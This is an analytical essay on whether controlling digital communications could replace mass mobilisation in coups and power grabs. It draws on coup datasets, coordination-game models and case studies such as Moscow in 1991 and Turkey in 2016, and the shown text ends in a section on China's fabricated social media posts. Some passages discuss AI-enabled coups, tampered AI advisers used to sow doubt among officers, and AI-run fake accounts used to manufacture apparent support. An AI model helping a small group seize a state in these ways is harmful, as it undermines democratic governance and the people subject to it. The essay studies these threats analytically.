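# Can control of digital communications replace mass mobilisation as a way for a small group to seize power?

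## What mass support does for people seizing power

To seize power is to gain or keep control of a state by breaking or undermining the rules that decide who governs. People who have done this have nearly always needed many others: voters to elect them, crowds to fill squares, soldiers to take ministries and clerks to run them afterwards. The most visible part of this help is mass mobilisation, in which large numbers of people act together for a political end by voting, marching, striking or fighting.

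Since the 2000s, much of political life has moved onto phones and online services run by a fairly small number of governments and companies. Some writers think that whoever controls communications gains a shortcut to power. Lisa Klaassen, in Engelsberg Ideas' *After the Eighth Great Power*, starts from the Nazis' use of radio and argues that new communications technologies "redefine who can seize power". Whether they are right depends on what mass supporters did for the people who seized power, and that varies with how they seized it.

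### Revolution, coup and self-coup

In a revolution, large numbers of people from outside the state bring down its government and replace it. Revolution requires mass mobilisation by definition.

A military coup is the sudden, illegal removal of a government by part of its armed forces. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) uses a broader definition that covers any illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne concede that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it helps classify ambiguous cases such as the 1991 Soviet coup, which failed by this measure because the plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. The definition includes civilian plotters because ministers often start a coup alone and the army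 decides later whether it succeeds. Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

By this definition Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. By October 2023, according to VOA's *Coups in Africa*, their count had reached 492 attempts and 245 successes. On 29 August 2026 they tentatively added an attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, which includes a wide array of events, lists 472 realised coups and 408 failed attempts from 1945 to early 2026. John Chin, in Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel* (2025), gives 299 successes in 601 attempts since 1946. Although the totals differ widely, about half of the attempts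 succeed in all three datasets.

In the remaining route, a leader lawfully wins an election and then carries out a self-coup, removing the checks on their own power. Powell and Thyne leave out self-coups because nobody unseats the executive. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) lists 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022, in regimes of every kind. Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, counted 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, and a third took place in the last decade of that period. Chin and Wright exclude Evo Morales's escape from term limits in Bolivia in 2017 because the courts approved it. A series of such lawful steps can still weaken the rules that limit a leader's power, so the self-coup figures understate how often elected leaders entrench themselves.

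### Coups already do without crowds

Military coups are relevant to whether mass mobilisation can be replaced, because plotters have long seized power without it. In July 2023, for example, Niger's presidential guard overthrew the president without needing mass protests or an election.

The count of successful coups is an upper limit on the number that succeeded without a crowd, because some of them followed mass protests. Several earlier scholars made the absence of "overt mass participation" part of their definition of a coup, but Powell and Thyne did not. VOA's list of leaders deposed in African coups includes Hosni Mubarak of Egypt, who fell in February 2011 after weeks of enormous protests. Protests also did much to bring down President Andry Rajoelina of Madagascar in October 2025. Young protesters had been on the streets for weeks when an elite army unit, CAPSAT, changed sides and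 Rajoelina fled. The Institute for Security Studies recounts that the constitutional court then handed power to the unit's colonel, and that the African Union and the southern African regional bloc could not agree on whether to treat the event as unconstitutional.

What plotters rely on in place of a crowd is other officers. The working paper *coups and regimes* sets out why this is hard. A coup is illegal, so the plotters must stay a small and secret group. Secrecy stops them from recruiting openly, which the sitting leader can do every day. They cannot be sure how the other factions in the army will react, and each conspirator has the option of betraying the plot for a safer reward. A coup is worth attempting only if

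$$p \times B > (1-p) \times C$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *B* the value of winning and *C* the cost of failing. Rearranged, this means that *p* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*). The working paper treats *B* and *C* as equal, because nobody can measure either, and so arrives at a threshold of one half. That is a convenience more than a finding. For an officer who thinks a firing squad three times as bad as the presidency is good, the threshold is three quarters.

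The outcomes don't quite fit either. If every plotter acted only when the odds were better than even, and judged those odds correctly, more than half of all attempts would succeed, but the actual share is 49.9 per cent. The working paper attributes this partly to irrational plotters and partly to people who strike because they are about to lose everything anyway, as Idi Amin did in Uganda in 1971 when President Obote was trying to take away his command.

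The inequality still helps show where control of communications could matter. *p* depends mostly on what other officers will do, which depends largely on what they think everyone else is doing. Someone who controlled the information reaching them might raise *p* without recruiting anybody. But a group with no officers, however well it controls information, starts from a position no military plotter has ever been in, and digital control would have to replace both the officers and the crowd.

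Elected leaders who try to seize more power also need the army's cooperation. In "Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups" (*Journal of Democracy*, 2024), Sharan Grewal points out that presidents have used soldiers to shut parliaments, repress protests and try opponents in military courts, and that attempts in Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001, and Peru and Brazil in 2022 failed when the army refused. Self-coups have a high success rate, but incumbents still depend on others, and they start with an army that is already used to obeying them.

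### Five things that supporters provide

The most obvious thing mass support provides is votes. Winning an election gives a leader legal title to office, and with it the budget, the civil service and command of the army. Revolutionaries and military officers can seize power without votes, but elected leaders need them, and need them again at the next election. This is one reason why about 40 per cent of the self-coup attempts that Chin and Wright recorded in democracies aimed to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. A group that controlled what voters read, or how officials counted the ballots, would be trying to produce a winning total.

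Mass support also makes a group's strength visible. A person's best choice between joining a takeover, resisting it and staying at home depends on what they expect others to do. A full square helps people coordinate, because everyone can see the crowd and knows that everyone else can see it too. A crowd is also hard to fake, since each person in it had to turn up and take a risk. Online displays of support take much less effort and risk, and people who know this may discount them.

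Third, mass support helps secure obedience from soldiers, police and officials. People seizing power need them to arrest ministers, guard buildings, sign decrees and refuse to hear appeals, and are in danger if they defect. Chin and Wright note that officers can lose their nerve and defect when masses of people come out against a coup. But favours and professional habit can also help secure obedience. Before President Kais Saied of Tunisia froze parliament in 2021, he had given a long-neglected army promotions and a ministry. One general whom Grewal interviewed also thought that refusing the order would itself have been "intervention into the political arena".

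Mass movements have also used party militias, informers and sympathetic neighbours to stop opponents organising. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had no such means when he declared martial law on 3 December 2024. He sent troops to the National Assembly, but 190 of its 300 members, including 18 from his own party, got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, holds that Yoon had loyalists in crucial commands and failed only because the opposition parties and civil society resisted so quickly. Chin and Wright put more weight on his failure to win over his own party's leaders beforehand. The two accounts are compatible, because politicians find it easier to abandon a leader when they can see others doing so, and Yoon never stopped them from seeing it.

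Finally, supporters supply the staff to govern afterwards. A new ruler needs people to collect taxes, run hospitals, pay the army and staff provincial police stations. A coup is usually counted as successful if the new rulers hold power for seven days, which is too short a time for an empty ministry to matter much. The need for staff becomes pressing after some months, and a group that has frightened off or purged the old civil service has to replace it.

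These five contributions are not equally necessary. Military coups show that a group can take a state without votes, and often without any display of popular strength. But every route to power has required obedience, and nobody has held a state for long without staff. Evidence that digital control can supply votes or an impression of popularity would therefore leave open whether it can secure obedience and staff, which is harder.

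### The infrastructure and who controls it

Communication infrastructure here means the networks, platforms, messaging services, data stores and AI assistants through which people inform themselves and organise. Different parties control different layers of it.

| Layer | Who runs it | What control of it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Cables and mobile networks | Telecoms companies under national licence, some of them state-owned; large technology companies own a growing share of undersea cables | Cutting or slowing service in a town or a whole country; recording who contacts whom |
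| App stores and cloud hosting | Apple and Google for most phones outside China; Amazon, Microsoft and Google for much of the world's cloud | Removing an app, or taking down a service that rents its servers |
| Platforms and feeds | Meta, Google's YouTube, TikTok, X | Deciding which posts each person sees; closing accounts |
| Messaging | Meta's WhatsApp, Tencent's WeChat, Telegram, Signal | Blocking users; reading messages that lack end-to-end encryption |
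| Data | Government registries and tax offices; platforms, banks and phone companies | Finding out who supports whom, where they live and what they fear |
| AI assistants | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a few others, including Chinese companies | Shaping answers to millions of private questions |

Control at the lower layers of digital communications is imprecise: an internet shutdown, a deliberate cut of internet access or of particular services, affects everyone in the area, including the banks and the offices of whoever ordered it. Higher layers allow much finer control. For example, feed ranking, the automatic choice and ordering of the posts a platform shows each user, can differ between users, and they may never notice a change.

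Governments and companies hold different kinds of power over these layers. A government can send police to a telecoms company's offices, but it may have no way to make a foreign platform alter its feed other than threatening its local staff or blocking it. The platform's owner has no police but can alter the feed for a whole country. Platform ownership is also concentrated. *The Political Effects of Social Media Platforms on Different Regime Types* (2021) noted that Facebook (now Meta) owned four of the seven most popular social platforms, and described the Chinese service WeChat as covering almost every part of its users' lives. Owning a platform is not enough to decide who gains from it, because, according to the essay, governments, their domestic opponents and foreign powers all work through the same platforms, with results that differ from one regime to the next.

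### Four kinds of small group

A sitting government starts with more advantages than other groups trying to seize power. It commands the army and the civil service by default, licenses the networks, holds the registries, and can present each step as an official act. But it may lack votes or a way to stop its opponents from organising.

A military faction with weapons and some officers can occupy a television station or a telephone exchange, but it has no established authority over the rest of the army or over companies abroad. According to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, soldiers announced on Benin's state television in December 2025 that they had suspended the constitution, but had lost control a day later.

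By contrast, a private owner of platforms or AI systems may hold several layers of the infrastructure outright but have no soldiers, judges or tax collectors. The owner's engineers can also refuse to cooperate, leak information or resign.

Hackers have the least secure hold, because access that depends on a security flaw lasts only until somebody finds the flaw or disconnects the system. Even the undemanding test of a successful coup requires holding power for seven days. Hackers also have no authority of their own, so to issue orders they would have to impersonate someone whom soldiers and officials already obey.

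### The strong claim and the weak claim

"Digital takeover" can refer to two different claims. The strong claim is that control of communication infrastructure is enough by itself for a small group to seize a state, with no crowd behind it and no officers or officials knowingly on its side. The weak claim is that such control reduces the number of people a group needs, by supplying some of what supporters would otherwise have provided.

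Few authors defend the strong claim in that form. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) come closest in *AI-Enabled Coups*, where they argue that a single person might one day seize a state. But their argument depends on AI systems doing the work of soldiers and civil servants, which goes well beyond controlling what people read. Without such systems, the strong claim requires that control of communications can secure obedience and staff, even for an owner or intruder who starts with neither. A president who dominates the news and seizes power with the cooperation of the generals is therefore not evidence for it.

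The weak claim is easier to believe and easier to support with bad evidence. If officers overthrow a government and shut down the internet on the same night, the shutdown may not explain their success, because about half of all coup attempts succeeded in the decades before the internet existed. Good evidence would compare similar attempts with and without digital control, or measure an effect on one of the five contributions. The size of the effect also matters. The weak claim would be true even if digital control only cut the number of officers a plot needs from forty to thirty, making it slightly easier to keep secret. It would be far more serious if a leader who had lost the voters could stay in office anyway, or if a company's owner could seize power without any officers.

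## How control of broadcasting decides military coups

Military plotters who act without mobilising a crowd still tend to go early to the state radio or television station and announce that they are in charge. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, explained why this matters in his book *Seizing Power* (2014). He analysed coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and looked most closely at seven in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, drawing on hundreds of hours of interviews.

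### Why officers back the side they expect to win

Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem, in which officers want to do whatever they expect the others to do. A review in Good Authority contrasts this with two older views, one that a coup is a battle won by the side with more military power, and the other that it is something like an election won by the side with more support.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) sets out Singh's reasons for rejecting comparisons of coups to battles and elections. The two sides in a coup belong to the same country and want to govern it afterwards, so they hesitate to use heavy force, and the losers usually surrender or flee. As for elections, most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They looked for the likely winner, partly out of self-interest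 and partly because they felt responsible for their soldiers.

Fear of civil war also pushes officers toward the side that seems to be winning. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh describes officers who backed such a side, despite disliking it, to avoid bloodshed. They still worry about the Spanish Civil War, which began with a coup that neither side could win outright.

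If officers choose like this, plotters gain by making their victory look settled. Singh calls this "making a fact". In an effective announcement, the plotters say that the coup has already succeeded and that the army supports it, and spend little time on their grievances. Officers who believe them join or stand aside, which makes the claim true.

Like a crowded public square, a broadcast suits this purpose because everyone in the audience knows that the others are hearing it too. Singh told the American radio programme On the Media in July 2016 that Twitter is good at spreading information but "spreads it privately". A colonel who reads on his phone that the government has fallen can't tell whether the other colonels have read the same report or believed it.

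### What an officer needs to believe

Some invented numbers show how little the plotters need to achieve. Suppose an officer gains 2 by picking the winning side, loses 10 by picking the losing side, and gets 0 by staying neutral. Let *p* be the chance of success that the officer gives the coup. Joining pays

$$2p - 10(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if *p* is more than 5 in 6. Resisting pays

$$2(1-p) - 10p$$

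which is above zero only if *p* is less than 1 in 6. Anywhere between these values, the officer does best by staying in the barracks.

The plotters therefore have an easier task than the government, which has to keep its defenders almost certain that it will survive. If the plotters can raise a loyal commander's estimate of their chance of success from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4, the commander stops defending the government, and the plotters need nothing more from most of the army.

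The same numbers determine how convincing a broadcast has to be. A commander who gives the coup a 1 in 10 chance of success puts the odds at 1 to 9. Hearing the plotters on the radio multiplies those odds by how many times likelier such a broadcast is from a plot that will succeed than from one that will fail. The commander becomes neutral at odds of 1 to 5, which requires a broadcast only 1.8 times as likely from a successful plot. The commander joins at odds of 5 to 1, which requires one 45 times as likely. A single announcement could plausibly make the commander neutral, but would almost never be enough to make the commander join.

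Doubt alone does not remove a president, but a very small force can be enough if most of the army is waiting to see what happens. In Dahomey, now Benin, about 60 paratroopers brought down General Christophe Soglo in December 1967. In Ghana in February 1966, some 500 or 600 soldiers from an army of around 10,000 began the overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah while he was travelling in Asia. About 150 soldiers and police captured President Léon M'ba of Gabon in February 1964. The plotters had neutralised Gabon's own forces but not the French troops, who restored M'ba within two days, so the coup fails the usual test of holding power for a week.

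### Why insiders succeed more often than captains

If Singh is right, the people best able to make a claim of victory believable should succeed most often. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compiles 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 and sorts them by who led them. Officers from the political elite, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of ruling juntas, succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts. All other officers succeeded in 29 per cent. The familiar overall success rate of about one half is an average of the two groups.

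This division follows rank only roughly. Albrecht and colleagues class Gamal Abdel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt as an outsider coup, although a general took part. They class his 1954 coup as an insider coup, although he was only a colonel, because by then he sat on the junta. Singh separates generals, middle-ranking officers who command fighting units, and junior officers and enlisted men in his data, and he too finds that the chance of success rises with rank.

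Singh's explanation is that senior officers' connections and influence let them shape what the rest of the army hears. In a review of *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) points out that higher rank may also simply bring more troops and weapons. He adds that Singh's statistical case rests on only two correlations, with rank and with the outcomes of earlier coups in the same country. On the second correlation, Beth Rabinowitz argues in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that officers may blame an earlier failure on its leader's incompetence, and so ignore it when a respected new leader appears.

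Sometimes the person who decides a coup outranks every general. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it. Orbach describes a similar case in Tokyo in February 1936, when junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre. The senior generals were divided until Emperor Hirohito ordered them to put the rising down, after which no one with influence could support the rebels.

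Orbach uses this case against Singh's view that ideology and civilians hardly matter. He also cites the German officers' plot of July 1944. The plotters failed to take the radio stations, and their supporters began to desert them after the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on air that Hitler was alive. But both sides had assumed from the start that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived, however many generals claimed to have joined. Singh's sample starts in 1950 and seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, so it includes few leaders with this kind of authority. These cases are consistent with a weaker form of his theory, in which officers try to guess what the others will do, based partly on whom the others already revere.

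### Counting heads and counting weapons

Economists model the same problem as a global game of regime change. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) sets out the standard version and adapts it to data on coups. A large number of people each decide whether to attack a regime of strength *θ*. If the share who attack is at least *θ*, the regime falls and each attacker gains *b*. Otherwise, each attacker loses *k*. People who stay out get nothing. The players can be either citizens or officers.

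If everyone knew the regime's strength, *θ*, exactly, and it lay between 0 and 1, there would be two stable outcomes. Everyone could attack because they expected the others to attack, or everyone could stay at home because they expected the others to stay at home. The model avoids this ambiguity by giving each person a private, slightly mistaken estimate of *θ*. Each person then attacks only if their estimate falls below a cutoff.

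When the estimates are very precise, a person exactly at the cutoff regards every level of turnout as equally likely. Call the strongest regime that still falls *θ\**. This person then expects the attack to succeed with probability 1 − *θ\**, and is indifferent between attacking and staying out when

$$b(1-\theta^*) = k\theta^* \quad\text{so that}\quad \theta^* = \frac{b}{b+k}$$

In the officer's example, the gain is 2 and the loss is 10, so *θ\** is 1/6. A regime that a third of the officers could bring down would survive even if they would all gain from its fall, because each doubts that enough of the others will act.

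The exact formula deserves less trust than the general idea. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that found only limited support for the predictions global games make about behaviour. In other experiments they cite, a simpler model, in which people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do, often fitted better.

In the standard model, everyone who joins counts the same. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) drops this assumption. It models coups as a coordination problem among elites, in which an actor's weight comes from arms, command and proximity to power. Extra numbers add nothing, so "a mass mob is not a small coup". A captain whose company guards the palace can matter more than ten thousand demonstrators. If this is right, a digital group that learned to imitate a crowd would have gained something coup plotters don't need, and would still lack weapons and command.

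Capozza also argues that because the winners purge the losers, undecided officers hurry to choose a side instead of waiting for others to take the risk. In the earlier example, if an officer loses 4 by staying neutral whoever wins, joining is better when he puts the coup's chance of success above 1 in 2, and resisting is better below that. Staying neutral is then never the best choice, so raising a commander's estimate to 1 in 4 no longer helps the plotters. Spreading doubt works only where officers think they can safely wait. According to Capozza, a reputation for savagery helps plotters up to a point, after which officers fear the junta too much to want to join it.

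The model also explains why the success rate has stayed near one half. Plotters strike as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the rate reflects their balance of risk and reward and is little guide to the regimes they attack. This could explain the gap between insiders' and outsiders' success rates. If plotters act as soon as the expected gain from success matches the expected loss from failure, a success rate of 76.4 per cent means that they would lose about 3.2 times as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding. At a rate of 29 per cent, they would lose only 0.4 times as much as they would gain. Generals with a great deal to lose would wait for good odds, while captains would accept worse ones. Their different success rates would then reflect the odds each group requires before acting, and would be weak evidence that generals are better at controlling information.

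The same reasoning makes it hard to measure what digital control adds. If it made coups easier, plotters would attempt them in countries where they would previously have held back, so the number of attempts would rise while the share that succeeded could stay at one half. Baker and colleagues note that attempts have become rarer while success rates have remained fairly stable, and that stronger regimes, weaker incentives and changes in the flow of information could all be responsible. A steady success rate therefore doesn't mean that control of information has stopped mattering.

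### Moscow in 1991 and Turkey in 2016

In August 1991 a committee that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, detained Mikhail Gorbachev and declared a state of emergency. The coup failed even though the committee had weapons, commanded troops and was close to the centre of power, and even though, as Rabinowitz notes, the top officers supported it.

According to Orbach, Singh argues that the coup failed because the committee lost control of what people believed. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, had far less force. But his side ran a large campaign, much of it misinformation, to persuade the army and the public that the plotters were decrepit old men and that soldiers were leaving them in great numbers. State television itself showed Yeltsin speaking from a tank on the first evening. The exaggerated reports of defection had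 much of the effect of real defections, because the plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off the assault on the Russian parliament at the last moment.

The crowds around the parliament also mattered, and the two causes are hard to separate. An officer who hears that other units are defecting and knows that civilians surround the building has two reasons to hesitate. Still, the case shows that a group with nearly all the weapons can lose if it leaves a rival able to communicate.

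Turkey had six coup attempts before 2016, four of them successful, according to *Turkey: How the Coup Failed* (Esen and Gumuscu, 2017). When the army took power in 1980, the country had one main television station, which the government controlled (The Japan Times, 2016).

On the evening of 15 July 2016, a faction of the Turkish army attempted another coup. Soldiers forced a presenter to read their statement on TRT, the state broadcaster, but never gained control of the internet and phone networks (The Intercept, 2016). President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan video-called CNN Türk, a private channel, and told people to go into the streets while a journalist held the phone up to the studio camera. The soldiers forced CNN Türk off the air only later in the night, when the coup was already failing.

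Rabinowitz objects to Singh's account because the Turkish plotters captured TRT, CNN Türk and a major newspaper and still lost. But the president had already spoken when they took CNN Türk, which weakens her objection. Singh told On the Media that the plotters were wrong to leave a rival channel running and to have a newscaster read an anonymous statement. A general who appears on air himself gives other officers a reason to believe him, because he would be unlikely to take that risk unless he expected to win.

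Events outside the studios are a better argument against Singh's theory. Orbach writes that angry crowds surrounded the tanks and that all the main opposition parties denounced the coup, and he concludes that Singh was too quick to dismiss street protest. In Capozza's terms, the crowd had no weight of its own, but it physically obstructed soldiers and gave other officers visible evidence that the coup was failing.

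An open internet was only part of the reason people turned out. Esen and Gumuscu argue that the governing party's access to public and private resources, and its control over conventional and social media, helped it mobilise supporters. The side that stopped the coup already dominated the country's communications. A government in that position can use them to bring out a crowd in its own defence, so digital control seems to reinforce mass mobilisation rather than replace it.

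The plotters also hurt their chances by failing to seize Erdoğan himself. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, found that, with other factors held at typical values, plotters who captured the incumbent had about an 84 per cent chance of success, against 25 per cent for those who did not. Strong plots are better at both capturing leaders and winning, so the gap overstates the effect of capture. Capture still helps, partly because a captured leader can't call a television station. In Mali in 2020, soldiers put President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta on national television to announce his resignation.

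### How a free press can protect a ruler

Censorship can protect a ruler from protest but leave the ruler more exposed to a coup. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* (Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, 2021) models this trade-off. Citizens who learn from a free press that their ruler is bad may rise up, but citizens who learn that their ruler is good may protest to restore the ruler after a coup. Officers who expect such protests are less likely to attempt a coup.

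In the model, a ruler is either good or bad, and chooses how free the press will be before learning which. The press then either reports the truth or reveals nothing. An officer decides whether to attempt a coup, and citizens decide whether to protest against whoever now holds power. In the basic version, the officer knows no more about the ruler than the citizens do. The chance that a protest succeeds depends on how burdensome protesting is, how large the protest needs to be, and how confident citizens are that they want a change.

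To illustrate the size of the trade-off, suppose citizens initially think there is a 3 in 4 chance that the ruler is good. A protest supporting the ruler after a coup would then succeed 20 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent if citizens were certain the ruler was good. A protest against a ruler they knew to be bad would also succeed 40 per cent of the time. The officer attempts a coup only if its chance of success is above 70 per cent.

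| Ruler's chance of staying in power | Total censorship | Fully free press |
|---|---|---|
| No officer able to attempt a coup | 100% | 90% |
| An officer able to attempt a coup | 20% | 75% |

A ruler who faces no threat of a coup is safer with censorship, because citizens who learn nothing do not protest. When an officer is ready to attempt a coup, a free press is safer. Under censorship the officer expects an 80 per cent chance of success and attempts the coup. A free press that shows the ruler to be good lowers that chance to 60 per cent, and the officer stays loyal. In a second version of the model, the officer knows privately whether the ruler is good. Citizens then treat a coup as a sign that the ruler was bad and become less willing to help the ruler, who therefore needs an even freer press.

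Boleslavsky and colleagues compare the Soviet Union in 1964 and 1991. When Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the public learned of it only afterwards. During the 1991 coup attempt, a partly free press allowed people to start protesting the same evening. The two cases also differ in other ways. Most importantly, Brezhnev's group had the support of the party leadership and faced no rival government in Moscow.

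Turkey fits the model less well, since Erdoğan's party had considerable control of the media and still brought people into the streets. In the model, the ruler must fix press freedom in advance, and the press can't take sides. A ruler who can switch channels on and off as needed may be able to suppress protest in ordinary times and call people into the streets during a coup. But people still have to trust the call, and many of those who came out in Turkey were defending an elected president they already supported.

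### Is the radio station still worth seizing?

Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968) is the best-known account of how coups are carried out, and it advised plotters to use a monopoly over broadcasting. In the preface to the revised edition (2016), Luttwak says that plotters can't expect to gain much these days from seizing "the radio station". Even very small countries may now have a dozen broadcasters, and broadcasting of any kind matters less as people get their news through social media.

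The first reason holds up well. Earlier plotters benefited less from holding a station than from the lack of any other. Turkey had one main channel in 1980 but many in 2016, when Erdoğan needed only one working channel to reach the public. Even in the radio age, capturing a station was of little use without loyal troops. Plotters in Ghana in 1967 broadcast their message and caused enough confusion to discourage senior officers from opposing them, but middle-ranking officers loyal to the government then arrested them.

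Luttwak's second reason is weaker. Erdoğan reached the nation through a phone, but a television channel showed him to everyone at once. Plotters still act as if television matters, as the soldiers in Benin did in December 2025, but they now have more channels to shut down. In Myanmar in 2021 the army cut internet and phone connections as well as television, whereas in South Korea in 2024 the president left the internet and phones running and lawmakers used them to gather.

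The effect of an online announcement also depends on the power of the people behind it. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* describes a so-called e-coup in Turkey in 2007, in which the army intervened by posting a commentary on its website. The post was alarming because that army had removed governments before. The governing party called an early election, won it, and put the candidate the army opposed into the presidency.

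A group that controlled a country's platforms could reach more people than any radio station and show them all the same message at once, but it would lose the evidence of strength that a broadcast used to provide. When a country had one guarded station, hearing the plotters on it meant that they had got past the guards, whereas a hacked account or a forged video of a general shows only that somebody has technical skill. If weak plots can produce such a message as easily as strong ones, the commander in the earlier example has no reason to change their estimate, and officers who know how good forgeries have become will want to hear from a colleague before they act.

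Cutting off that colleague may be the more useful form of control. A commander who can't reach the ministry or the next garrison, or who relies on an AI adviser that someone has tampered with, may well be left in doubt even without believing any announcement. This doubt would help a faction that already had a few hundred soldiers near the capital much more than a platform owner or hacker with none. The owner or hacker might keep every garrison in its barracks for a night, but would still need somebody to enter the palace and arrest the president.

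## Faking popular support online

Citizens deciding whether to protest face much the same coordination problem as officers during a coup. Suppose 70 per cent of a country's people want the president gone, and each would march if they thought most people agreed. If they all believe that only 30 per cent agree, nobody marches, and the president stays in power without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

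Fake accounts are better suited to changing what people believe others think than to changing people's own opinions. Posting the same opinion from a thousand accounts does not strengthen the argument for it, but a reader who takes the accounts for a thousand different people may conclude that the opinion is common. A group without supporters could hope to use fake accounts to look as if it had mass support.

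### Why propaganda can work on people who expect it

People who live under censorship usually know that the government manipulates what they hear. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) offers an explanation of why this manipulation can still work, and it does not assume that anyone is gullible.

The economist Edmond starts from the global game described earlier, with citizens as the players and *θ* as the regime's strength. He assumes that every citizen wants the regime to fall, so propaganda in this model does not change anyone's political views. Citizens are unsure only how hard the regime would be to bring down, and therefore how many others will try.

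The regime knows its own strength. It can secretly put effort *â* into looking stronger than it is, for example by bullying editors, and more effort costs more. Citizens learn about the regime from a number of media outlets, each of which gives weight *r* to reporting the truth and 1 − *r* to pleasing the regime. A citizen who averages the reports ends up with the estimate

$$x_i = \theta + (1-r)\hat{a} + \varepsilon_i$$

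where *ε* is that citizen's own error. Edmond calls *r* the reliability of information. The quantity of information, *α*, is the precision of the average, which rises with the number of outlets.

Citizens understand all of this, including how much effort a regime would make at each level of strength, but they don't know how strong their own regime is. A regime that is bound to fall makes no effort, because it would be wasted. If each unit of effort is equally burdensome, a very strong regime makes none either, and the regimes in between all exaggerate just enough to look like the same stronger regime. A citizen whose estimate is near that level can't tell how much exaggeration to subtract.

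If all regimes exaggerated by the same amount, citizens would deduct it. Edmond also shows that if citizens could act as one person with very precise information, they would see through the manipulation and bring down every regime that an uprising could topple. But real citizens act separately on slightly different estimates, and each has to guess how the others have corrected theirs.

### When more information helps the ruler

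Suppose citizens join an uprising only if they think it at least as likely to succeed as to fail. Without manipulation, the cutoff strength is 0.5, so a regime falls if fewer than half the citizens could bring it down. Below a certain quantity of information, manipulation isn't worthwhile for the regime and the cutoff stays at 0.5. Solving Edmond's equations for four times that quantity gives a cutoff of about 0.40, so a regime that 45 per cent of citizens could overthrow now survives. At a hundred times that quantity, the cutoff is about 0.14. As the quantity grows further, the cutoff approaches zero.

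More information helps the regime because it brings people's estimates closer together. When reports are precise, nearly everyone's estimate is close to the average, so a small exaggeration that shifts the average can move most of the population from protesting to staying at home. The same exaggeration changes few decisions when vague reports leave estimates widely spread.

Greater reliability hurts the regime in the same circumstances where more information helps it, because a less compliant press makes exaggeration harder. Edmond finds that a given percentage rise in reliability, measured by how hard it is to exaggerate, has twice the effect of the same percentage rise in quantity. Radio in Nazi Germany helped the regime both by giving people more information and by making it less reliable. Social media can increase both quantity and reliability, and if the two rise by similar percentages,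 the regime is more likely to fall.

Manipulation can also backfire. If each increase in manipulation is harder than the last and information is scarce, the regime falls more easily than it would if it couldn't manipulate information at all, so it would benefit from being able to promise credibly to leave the media alone. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, finds a related result for policymakers who take a costly step to deter an attack. When citizens' private information is imprecise, the step helps policymakers in a strong position and harms those in a weak one.

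AI-run accounts matter in this model mainly because they lower the cost of exaggeration. In the version with a constant cost per unit, the cutoff depends only on the quantity of information divided by the square of that cost, so cutting the cost to a tenth helps the regime as much as a hundredfold increase in information. In the example above, it would lower the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.14. This is a large effect, but Edmond supports the theory with historical illustrations and does not measure the effect's size. The model also describes a ruler who wants people to stay at home, which is easier than getting them to act.

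### What Chinese officials post

China has the best-documented programme of fake public comment. Journalists, scholars and Chinese internet users long believed that the "50-cent party", supposedly paid half a yuan per post, spent its time arguing with the government's critics. King, Pan and Roberts tested this belief in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017), using emails that an anonymous blogger had leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. They found 43,757 posts in 2,341 emails, many of them sent in by workers to claim credit.

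More than 200 government agencies, including the tax and sports bureaus, produced nearly all of these posts. King and colleagues found no sign that anyone was paid 50 cents a post, or that software wrote the posts. In a random sample of 200 posts, none argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. About 80 per cent of the full set was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs.

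The posts came in bursts, often when protest was likely. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office circulated a message about the violence at 5.30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". King and colleagues infer that the aim is to change the subject. That would match China's censorship, which allows much criticism but stops discussion that could lead to collective action.

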